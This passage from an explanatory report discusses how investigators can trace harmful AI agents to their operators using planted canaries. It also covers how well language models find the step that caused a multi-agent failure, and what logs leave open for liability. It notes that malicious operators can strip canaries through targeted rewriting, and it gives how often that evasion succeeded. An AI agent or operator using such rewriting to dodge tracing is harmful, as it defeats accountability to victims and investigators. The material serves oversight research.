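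Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method for tracing an agent to its operator without the operator's cooperation. The victim can see what the agent does but not who runs it. The company hosting the model has logs that identify its customers, but it can't tell which session the victim means. In the Hugging Face attack, investigators learned whose agents were responsible only when Hugging Face's and OpenAI's inquiries were connected.

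In this method, an authorised body, such as the police, puts a distinctive signal called a canary into something the agent will read and records when the agent reads it. The model's host then searches its logs from around that time for the canary and finds the account running the agent.

With a cooperative operator, the canary can be a made-up reference code, and in the tests the host found every code that reached the model. A malicious operator could rewrite incoming text to remove such codes. Chocron and colleagues therefore also use combinations of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and topic, that the agent needs for its task. In the tests below, they planted five features and required a match on three or four:

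| What the agent handled | Marked sessions found | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The false matches matter because a host may have many sessions to search. If 10,000 conversations were active at the time, a false-match rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches alongside the right one. A stricter test with nine features reduces this to about 20 but detects only 79% of marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the matches as candidates for investigators to review.

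The method doesn't cover agents whose operators run the model on their own computers. It is also poorly suited to delayed harm, because the agent must still be active to read a new canary. A victim who kept a distinctive text that the agent once read could ask the host to search its logs for that text instead, but only until the host deletes them.

### Finding the step that went wrong

Investigators who have the log still have to find the action that caused the harm. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models can do this for teams of agents. They collected 184 failed runs from 127 systems, and three experts labelled the decisive error in each, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed.

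The best method for identifying the responsible agent, which gave a model the whole log at once, was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for identifying the exact step, which went through the log one step at a time, was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. Accuracy fell towards zero on the longest logs. The methods were more useful in aggregate, since all of them correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures in one frequently tested system.

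Newer methods trace how information passes from one step to the next. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identified the right agent in up to 72.3% of the same runs and the right step in up to 52.7%. On a second set of runs, where researchers had inserted errors, the best score for identifying the exact step was 80.3%.

Some of the remaining errors may be reasonable disagreements. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that experts differed about which step caused a failure in up to about 60% of cases. For example, one expert may think the agents should have searched the web first, while another accepts that they started by writing code. Scoring the methods against a single correct answer then makes them look worse than they are.

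The definition of a decisive error is a version of the but-for test and has similar problems. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) note in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that several steps can meet the definition. If one agent misreads a number and a second fails to check it, correcting either might save the task. Choosing the earliest step blames the first agent by convention. But in the bank example, no single correction would keep the branch open, so there would be no decisive error.

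### What a complete log leaves open

A complete log of rent-setting software would show every recommendation and whether the landlord followed it, but not what the landlord would have charged without the software. Economists would still need a comparison to estimate that. A log of the million borrowers would identify everyone who used the system but often not which 2,000 it harmed. A log can help identify who was harmed, though, when the harm results from a recognisable action. If an agent cancelled a loan payment it was supposed to make, the log could show that the borrower had the money and would have paid.

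Tracing also doesn't determine who should pay. A landlord may have accepted a recommendation that RealPage's software produced with data from other landlords, and a log can record these contributions without ranking them. In the settlements so far, the landlords are paying the tenants and RealPage is changing its software, a division the parties negotiated.
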